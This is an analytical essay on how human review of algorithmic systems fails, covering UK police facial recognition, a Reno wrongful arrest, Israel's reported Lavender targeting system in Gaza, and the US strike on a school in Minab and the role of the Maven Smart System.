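British police also search databases after a crime, which they call retrospective facial recognition. With live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they pass and compare them with a watchlist. The software alerts officers only when a face's similarity score exceeds a set threshold. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* describes tests of a system that Essex Police had paused over possible bias. At the threshold the force was using, the system recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist and very rarely flagged the wrong person. It was better at recognising men than women, and Black participants than people from other ethnic groups.

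The Home Office uses live facial recognition in immigration enforcement. In its 2026 data protection assessment, it wrote that "the technology does not make enforcement decisions", according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*. Staff must review each alert and make a second identity check before they act. This requirement is more specific than an instruction to investigate further, and an officer can check a person's documents on the spot. But the check protects people only if the officer is willing to accept its result when it contradicts the software's match.

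A 2023 case in Reno, Nevada, shows what can happen when police treat a match as more than a lead. A casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, but Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer, Richard Jager, suspected him of conspiring with someone at the vehicle licensing department. This looks like an extreme case of automation bias. Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and establish his identity with fingerprints.

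In January 2026 Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened and took full responsibility. He was a rookie following his sergeant's instructions. His force had no policy on such matches and, by his account, regularly arrested people based on them. That puts him close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although he could have believed the driving licence.

The ICO has examined how British police forces supervise facial recognition, starting with South Wales and Gwent. It reported a "high level of assurance" about the two forces' procedures (ICO, 2025). Trained staff oversaw the systems and no decisions were fully automated, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

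The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, draws on five audits and lists 107 recommendations, all of which the audited forces accepted at least in part. It found that forces urgently needed to establish clear senior oversight and accountability, and to ensure that staff were trained and understood their roles. Forces also needed to check their systems for accuracy and bias. The audits concentrated on governance and did not test the technology in detail, so they can't show how often officers overrule a wrong match.

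Forces generally complied better with the rules for live facial recognition than with those for retrospective searches, the kind that led to Williams's arrest. Testing in 2025 found that the algorithm British police use to search the Police National Database is more likely to produce wrong matches for some demographic groups. The Home Office and police chiefs plan to replace the algorithm and have given staff more training in the meantime. This leaves officers to catch mistakes that their leaders know the software is prone to make.

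## Israel's Lavender system and approval in seconds

Israeli commanders reportedly adopted the Lavender targeting system in the war in Gaza knowing that it was wrong about roughly one person in ten, and officers then spent about 20 seconds checking each name. Abraham (2024) reported this in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that the independent outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of what they told him.

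### From a score to an air strike

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Military data scientists had trained the system on known members, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, suggested that such a machine might look for features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses.

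In earlier wars Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It didn't know who most of the junior members were. Abraham reports that Lavender supplied the names, as many as 37,000 at its peak.

At first, officers used the lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and concluded that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that it belonged to a man, which he could tell from a voice. Neither group has women in its military wing, so a woman on the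 list was probably a mistake.

Officers then entered the names into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a target came home. The air force bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs if the target was junior. Two officers said the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians if the target was a junior member, and sometimes more than 100 if the target was a senior commander.

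### The military's account

The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, describes a procedure with several human decisions.

| Question | The officers, according to Abraham | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that scores people and marks likely militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
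| Who identifies a target? | Lavender, after which an officer checks that the person is male | An analyst who examines the evidence independently, with an intelligence officer's approval |
| Who decides on the strike? | Officers had permission to bomb if expected civilian deaths were within the limit | An operational commander, separately for each strike |
| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | A fixed number for all junior targets, which changed over time | No fixed number; commanders weigh the expected harm in each case |

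Elliott argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) that both accounts could be largely true, because the IDF describes how it designed the process, while the officers describe what people did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. Much of the IDF's reply is about what its directives require, and Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

The extra approvals in the IDF's procedure would also help less than they appear to if nobody after B. asked whether the man was a militant. B. said that a check on civilian harm followed his own, but a commander could spend an hour on that check and still accept without question that the man was a militant.

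The army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine and Local Call, an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's AI centre, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that people made the decisions. Abraham reports that the army first used the system in May 2021. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a tool, but not of how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

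### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten officers working twelve-hour days would finish in less than two days. If each name took 30 minutes, which is still quick for a decision to kill someone, the work would take 18,500 hours. The same ten officers would need five months, and a hundred would need about 15 days.

The army would have had to find a hundred trained people in the middle of a war, but that doesn't look impossible. It also didn't need to check all the names at once. The list peaked at 37,000 names, and its length changed with the threshold. Abraham doesn't report that officers reviewed or attacked everyone on it.

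B.'s account of his workload suggests that he spent 20 seconds on each name partly because the army required nothing more, and not only because he was short of time. He said he reviewed dozens of people a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 names would take 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, but if this had been his only task, he could have spent ten minutes on each name in a ten-hour shift.

Elliott looked for evidence of haste in the military's own announcements. The air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were available at any time, which gives each lawyer roughly 17 minutes per target, and he thought careful legal review was implausible at that rate. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that lawyers don't have to review every target because properly trained commanders can apply the law themselves. He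 also objected to Elliott's reliance on anonymous sources. Those 100 hours ended before the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists, so the strike rate reflects the pace of the whole campaign rather than Lavender's effect on it.

Several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to officers quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises the Guardian's interviews.

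### What a 10% error rate measures

If a tenth of the 37,000 people on the list didn't belong there, the system had wrongly marked 3,700, or about one in 600 of the people in Gaza who should not have been listed. At that rate, Lavender's flags were much more accurate than those in the border example, where more than 95% were wrong. But Lavender's mistakes could get people killed, whereas a border officer's mistake delays a traveller by three hours.

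The 10% error rate is uncertain, since with a sample of 300, chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Changes to the threshold could matter more. B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets it "attacked at a lower threshold", and the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 high scorers, of whom 10% were wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom 30% were wrong. Officers would still be quoting 10%, but the longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%.

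It's also unclear what counted as a mistake. Abraham writes in one place that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the tenth who were wrongly identified were not in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. A source who worked with the data scientists said they had included civil defence workers in the training data as Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

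Even an exact error rate would reveal little about who died in the strikes. One of the officers, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army struck 100 such houses, nobody survived, and ten of the marked men were civilians, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Ten of those civilians would die because Lavender marked them, and another 100 because they were in the same houses as those ten. The remaining 900 would die in houses where Lavender was right. A system that made no errors would spare at most 110 people, and the army would still kill ten civilians for every militant.

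Errors also arose after Lavender had marked a target. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Abraham describes a case in which officers determined that a man was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. The man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

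The army used to check after such strikes whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said the army dropped these checks for junior targets to save time. Supervisors therefore had an error rate for the list but not for the strikes, so they could not tell if results got worse.

### Decisions above the reviewing officer

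By the time B. saw a name, others had decided to bomb junior members at home, accepted 90% accuracy as enough, and set how many civilians could be killed with each man. They had also reserved guided bombs for more important people. A. said the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many civilian deaths. According to Elliott, Unit 8200 set the characteristics that Lavender searched for. B. didn't say who lowered the threshold on slow days, but he described superiors shouting for more targets.

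By listening to voices, B. could detect when Lavender had marked a woman, but not when it had mistakenly marked a civilian man, however conscientiously B. carried out the check. The army could have improved the results far more by raising the threshold or requiring a second source of intelligence than by asking B. to listen for longer.

The officers' position looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, and the IDF's account strengthens the resemblance. If, as the IDF says, the directives always required an independent examination, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name broke the rules and is at fault under the written procedure. If the officers are right, their superiors had told them that no such examination was necessary. But a person in a moral crumple zone also takes the blame, and so far most of the blame has gone to the machine and to senior commanders.

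The officers were not powerless either. They knew about the 10% error rate, so they can't plead ignorance in Thompson's sense. Another officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision. The army failed in its supervision by letting someone fairly junior make that decision, but he made it himself rather than approving someone else's choice.

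Some of the officers defended the system. One officer, B., trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. The IDF has claimed more broadly that its tools made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm, as quoted in a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald.

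B. has a point, because Lavender should be compared with tired and grieving analysts, whose error rate nobody has published. But suppose analysts working by hand had listed 50 people and been wrong about 20% of them. They would have marked ten people by mistake, compared with 3,700 for a system with half their error rate. The Unit 8200 commander's book described human analysts as a "bottleneck" that kept armies from producing enough targets, but removing that bottleneck multiplied the mistakes as well as the targets.

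### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. Israel hasn't joined the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be customary law, which would bind Israel anyway.

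"Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Halving the errors of a system that is wrong in 20% of cases would therefore justify more delay than halving the errors of one that is wrong in 1%.

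Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could endanger a civilian, whereas most lawyers had focused on the person who approves the recommendation. He uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration without assuming they are true.

The army first decides which classes of people it may lawfully attack, a step Wolf calls legal qualification. The IDF's position is that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), point out that this position depends on a disputed classification of the conflict. They argue that if Hamas fighters don't have combatant status, Israel may attack them only while they are taking part in hostilities, and so may not attack a man asleep at home. On that view, many strikes would have been unlawful even if Lavender had made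 no mistakes.

Classification means sorting individuals into those classes. Belonging to a WhatsApp group is only a clue to membership and doesn't make anyone a lawful target. Lavender combined many such clues. Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often a given combination is wrong. The army then has to set a threshold. In his example, 99% of people who match every clue are militants, but only half of all militants match every clue. Lowering the threshold finds more militants but also marks more civilians as militants. Wolf says a commander has to weigh these two effects against each other, so lowering the threshold because the day's targets have run out needs its own legal justification.

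Finally, the army has to find the person it has classified. Wolf compares failure at this step to a pilot bombing from so high that he can't tell the right factory from its neighbours, which makes the lawyers' careful work on the factory's status useless. Acting on a seven-hour-old report that a man was at home wastes earlier precautions in the same way.

The check that the target was male also counts as a precaution in Wolf's scheme, because the officer adds a fact that the system had not used. The check took little time and removed some errors. Whether the army had to do more depends on how many civilians a longer review would have saved and how many officers it would have needed. By the arithmetic above, a hundred officers could have spent half an hour on every name in about two weeks, so it is hard to argue that a review longer than 20 seconds was not feasible.

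### The dispute over a responsibility gap

According to Wiese and Langer, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross fear that officers who approve recommendations all day may stop feeling that they are deciding anything, and that commanders may be unable to supervise a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Officers and commanders could then each say they had no real control. Wiese and Langer wrote in response to this fear. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

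Wiese and Langer reply that no such gap exists, because the law already places duties on three groups of people. Those who build the system must choose training data that won't teach it to mark civilians. Commanders must supervise its use and make sure their subordinates obey the law, so the general authorisation to adopt the lists may have been a breach. The officers who use it must verify each target. A decision to give up control over the system may also be unlawful. The state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations.

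Matthias's responsibility gap fits Lavender poorly because it depends on nobody being able to predict what a learning machine will do. Commanders could not have known which names on the list were wrong, but they knew from the sample that about a tenth would be. Someone who authorises bombing from the list with that knowledge has accepted those errors in advance. This is closer to what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion than to a gap, since the commander could have withheld the authorisation and the officer could have rejected the name.

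Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, seems to agree. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, he called the technology problematic but said people had decided how to use it.

A duty is easier to establish than a war crime, which generally requires intent or knowledge. An officer who believed that nine names in ten were right may not have meant to attack a civilian in any particular case. A state can owe compensation even if no court could convict anyone. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, focuses on prevention. She wants commanders to have enough technical knowledge to question a recommendation and enough time to verify it. A commander with that training would also find it harder to claim later that he hadn't understood the system.

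### Responsibility without a vendor

The military reportedly built Lavender itself rather than buying it from a supplier, so the people who configured it and those who used it all worked for the IDF. As with the Home Office's IPIC, it is clear which institution is responsible but hard to tell which office within it is. Data scientists trained the system, Unit 8200 ran it, lawyers approved the limits on civilian deaths, and officers in target rooms signed off on the names. The IDF can answer any question about one of these offices by describing the duties of another.

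Companies supplied some of the technology used alongside Lavender. +972 Magazine reports that Israeli troops used Google's photo software to identify people in Gaza. A Google engineer called this a serious misuse. Andersin thinks facial recognition may have supplied data to Lavender, but nobody outside the military knows exactly what went into it.

### New evidence since 2024

The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, reported that senior officers had debated whether AI recommendations were receiving enough scrutiny. This suggests that supervisors knew of the problem, but does not show when they learned of it or what they did about it.

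Publications since then have added more legal argument than new facts about the system. Kurz's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) presents the work of Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who analysed Lavender and concluded that it violates the law of war. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each with its own legal defence. ICE's detention files had a similar effect, since each one recorded an individual assessment even though headquarters had settled most of the results. If Ben Daniel is right, reviewing the strikes one at a time would miss the decisions that mattered most.

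Outsiders still can't test either account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems. In its October 2026 update, the IDF restates that analysts identify targets and commanders approve strikes, but it gives no review times, thresholds or error rates. If the officers are wrong about the 20 seconds, the army could show it by publishing how long its analysts spent on each name in the autumn of 2023.

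## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Whereas Lavender reportedly gave the Israeli army the names of people it hadn't known about, the US military had known about the Minab building for years and had it on file as part of a naval base. People made that mistake long before the war, and the argument since the strike has been over what the military's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, added to it.

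### What Maven does

The US company Palantir supplies Maven to the Pentagon. The programme began in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts, and Palantir later developed it into a system for planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it at a Palantir conference in March. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Once a commander has chosen a target, it proposes which unit should attack, along what route and with which weapons. Stanley said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

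Maven can also suggest targets. For example, a commander can ask for a list of radar stations ranked by strategic importance, and after an attack the system can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said jobs that once took 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four.

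An officer still has to approve each strike, so Maven is a decision-support system. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which is running the war. He has stressed that people kept the final say over what to attack and when, while AI helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

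### Claude's disputed role

Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had become public just before the war, so early suspicion about the strike focused on Claude.

Reports differ on what Claude did. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a much larger one, citing earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, Reuters reported in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* that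 Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude, but could not determine whether the military had used Maven in the Iran strikes. Senior officials have since said that the military did use it.

Some of this disagreement may be over what counts as suggesting a target, which could include summarising a file or moving a site up a list. None of these accounts traces the targeting of the school to Claude, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. The military already had the building on record, so nobody needed a language model to find it. Claude could still have summarised or ranked that record, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

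### How the school stayed on file as a naval building

The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separating the school from those buildings went up between 2013 and 2016. Three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school was also in Iranian business listings.

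The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, supplied data that still labelled the school building as a military target, and Centcom officers used it to set the coordinates. The DIA was therefore the data owner, and Centcom commanders were the approvers.

At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst, who was studying possible future targets in Iran, recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool not linked to the official targeting database. The remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter published by his office that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

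That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it "unable to meet current needs". The DIA is responsible for both MIDB and its more automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. At least two tools that analysts use to record remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB.

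British border staff who used Helios had no proper way to report a wrong record, whereas the analyst could write a remark in the imagery tools and may reasonably have thought that was enough. Described as narrowly as Thompson recommends, the failure was that nobody had arranged for such remarks to prompt a review of the targeting record. The analyst could hardly have arranged that, but the officials who ran the databases could have. A remark can be mistaken, so it shouldn't change a record automatically, but it could put the record in a queue for review.

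Old images were also a problem, though their age may not explain the failure to identify the school, as most accounts suggest it does. Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. Unless seven years is a loose figure, or the military's pictures were worse than the commercial ones, somebody may have looked at a picture of a school and failed to recognise it because the file listed it as a base.

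The DIA had neglected this part of its database partly because it was concentrating on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, rather than on Iran's navy. Updating records is also slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets. By late February 2026 it was too late to do the same for Iran, but commanders could still have left the oldest entries off the first day's list.

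### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but the Minab base didn't have to be checked at that speed. Albergotti's sources said it would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from a list that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike, and reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to.

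US doctrine also offers a fuller check, called target vetting, which a commander can choose to order. Officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement over what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that nobody has established whether it used this fuller process.

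Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that, during the preparations, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were alerts to re-verify old intelligence in the platform where staff develop targets.

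Commanders could come to ignore such alerts. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry one, and four of those 400 are civilian buildings. Then 99% of the alerts are false alarms about real military sites, and a commander who has seen dozens of them will be inclined to dismiss the next. But checking each of the 400 for half an hour would take 200 hours, or two ten-hour days for ten people. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like Centcom. Or the commander could postpone those 400 strikes, though some real targets might then move or fire back.

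School staff had begun phoning parents to ask them to collect their children when the strike hit. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building, but the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* could not establish how many did.

The most careful death toll is by Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. It identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave an early figure of at least 165 civilians, and Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media made the number 168 famous, but accounts differ on what it counts. The Associated Press gives it as the total killed, while Cohen gives it as the number of children killed, along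 with 14 adults. Airwars' figures fit the Associated Press's account much better.

### What the Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found

An Air Force general from outside Centcom investigated the strike and submitted a report in April. The Pentagon has not published it. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials.

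According to Hindustan Times' summary, those officials blamed old intelligence, old imagery, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and the order for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. They also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

That would be an omission error. The staff would only have had to assume that they would see a warning if a record was wrong. This differs from what the Israeli officers described because it doesn't require anyone to have trusted a score.

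This seems to conflict with CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings, but both could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while staff were watching another, or if the alerts flagged only that a record was old. A warning that a record is seven years old could apply to hundreds of targets, while very few would have a school marked on a public map, and staff may have been counting on Maven to warn them about the school.

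The staff cuts are better documented. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that from 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm. Their strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said everyone there knew the lists were out of date.

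An updated no-strike list might well have saved the school. But the database was already wrong when the programme started, and the programme did not correct this record in the roughly three years it existed. The cuts removed one chance to catch the mistake, though no one can say how good that chance was.

### "Not responsible for the underlying data"

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In October, Sankar told CBS News that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that the likely cause was human error, but that people should wait for the final investigation.

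Palantir has a strong case on the data. The DIA owned the record, and a company that supplies a planning tool can't be expected to know what every building in Iran is for. The second half of the sentence is harder to accept without seeing the contract, which may have required Maven to check the age of its sources. If Centcom staff believed that Maven would catch outdated intelligence, they had the opposite understanding of the tool, and either Palantir, when it trained them, or their own superiors should have corrected it. American police, by contrast, had a warning printed on their facial recognition results.

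After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence, search for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Sankar described this as double-checking work "outside the process that we own". The new tools show that such a check was technically possible within months, so the Pentagon could presumably have asked for one earlier. Building them after the strike does not amount to an admission that the earlier system was faulty.

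Tools for finding bad intelligence also change Palantir's position in future cases, because staff who have them will have good reason to rely on them. If a tool fails to catch an error and another school is struck, the company will find it much harder to argue that finding such errors was never its job. Even then, the victims' families would probably get nothing from Palantir, because military contractors are protected from product liability claims. Crootof points out that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects instead.

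### Whom each explanation leaves answerable

People who agree on most of the facts still blame different parts of the chain.

| Explanation | Who would have to answer | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts missed the school or failed to correct the record | The DIA and the people who reviewed the site | Why nobody caught the mistake before a planned strike |
| Staff expected Maven to catch bad intelligence | Centcom staff, whoever trained them, and possibly Palantir | Why the existing warnings made no difference |
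| Commanders ignored warnings to save time | The commanders who approved the targets | Why the record was wrong for about ten years |
| The Pentagon scrapped its safeguards | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his staff | Why the mistake survived while the safeguards existed |
| People make the final decisions | The officer who approved the strike | Whether that officer could have known |

Former military officials offered the first explanation within weeks of the strike. Albergotti, who reports their view, argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times that the error looked like an ordinary human one. A similar error occurred in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA used old maps and told the military that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was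 the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people.

This explanation is convincing about where the mistake began, but it can put too much of the blame on the analysts, including the one who noticed the school. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it, so the senior officials who let the profession decline are responsible too.

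The March accounts and Bloomberg's later one conflict less than the headlines suggest. If a person mislabelled the school and others then assumed software would find the mistake, the error was entirely human and also involved too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg's sources could draw on months of interviews, but they were anonymous and the report itself is secret.

Cooper's assurance is probably accurate. No public evidence shows that Maven or any other system decided to attack the school by itself. But an officer who approves a strike on a naval building, unaware of the school, hasn't meaningfully decided to attack a school either. His responsibility depends on whether he had a duty to check and an opportunity to do so. Doctrine makes commanders responsible for distinguishing military from civilian targets, and if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders set aside a warning. On the evidence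 so far, those commanders bear the most responsibility. Even without knowing about the school, they could have postponed the strike because the intelligence was old.

### How software can work as specified and still contribute

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials as saying that AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. This account does not clear the software, because a system can meet its specification and still make a disaster more likely.

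Suppose a planner asks for every naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz. The database holds 60 records with that label, but one of them is for a school. The system returns all 60, shows them on one map and proposes a suitable missile for each. The software performs every step correctly, and a missile hits the school. Testing the software would reveal no fault, because its specification covers how to process a record but not how to check whether the record is accurate.

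The simplest way the software contributes is by increasing the number of targets. At a hypothetical error rate of one record in 500, an air force that hits 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every five days, and one that hits 1,000 a day would hit two wrong ones daily. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, which would include about 26 mistakes at that rate. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

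Faster planning also means that fewer people handle each file. If five people work on a target and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing that it is a school, there is a 41% chance that at least one will notice. If software does the work of four of them, the chance falls to 10%, unless the software also checks. The Minab case limits this argument, because an analyst did notice the school and it made no difference. More staff would not have helped much if their remarks had gone into the same unconnected tool.

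Software can also make bad information look more reliable. A commander looking at eight or nine systems might see that two of them disagree, but once Maven has combined them, he sees one symbol on one map. It is unknown whether this happened in Minab, but it would help explain why staff thought someone or something had already reconciled the sources. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures and build them into how officers make decisions, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

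A better specification would help. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI project along the lines some targeting experts want, such as automatically comparing target records with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That check would probably have flagged this school. It would be less useful for a clinic that opened last month, or in a country with poor public maps. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions. The new checks would also give people more alerts to read, and commanders reportedly ignored alerts before this war.

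### The UN's findings and the unpublished report

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed and injured civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a second strike, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The mission's report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. As quoted by Hindustan Times, the finding is about a country rather than any officer or official.

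Crootof sees a gap in the law. She agrees that people should face criminal charges for wartime acts only if they acted wilfully, but this leaves the victims of genuine accidents without a remedy. She wants a system that would compensate them and give armed forces a reason to prevent such accidents. However, if commanders knowingly set aside warnings about old intelligence, the strike is harder to describe as simply an accident.

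The US government has not accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military investigation had concluded by 11 March that the United States carried out the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us", and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility and explain what had gone wrong.

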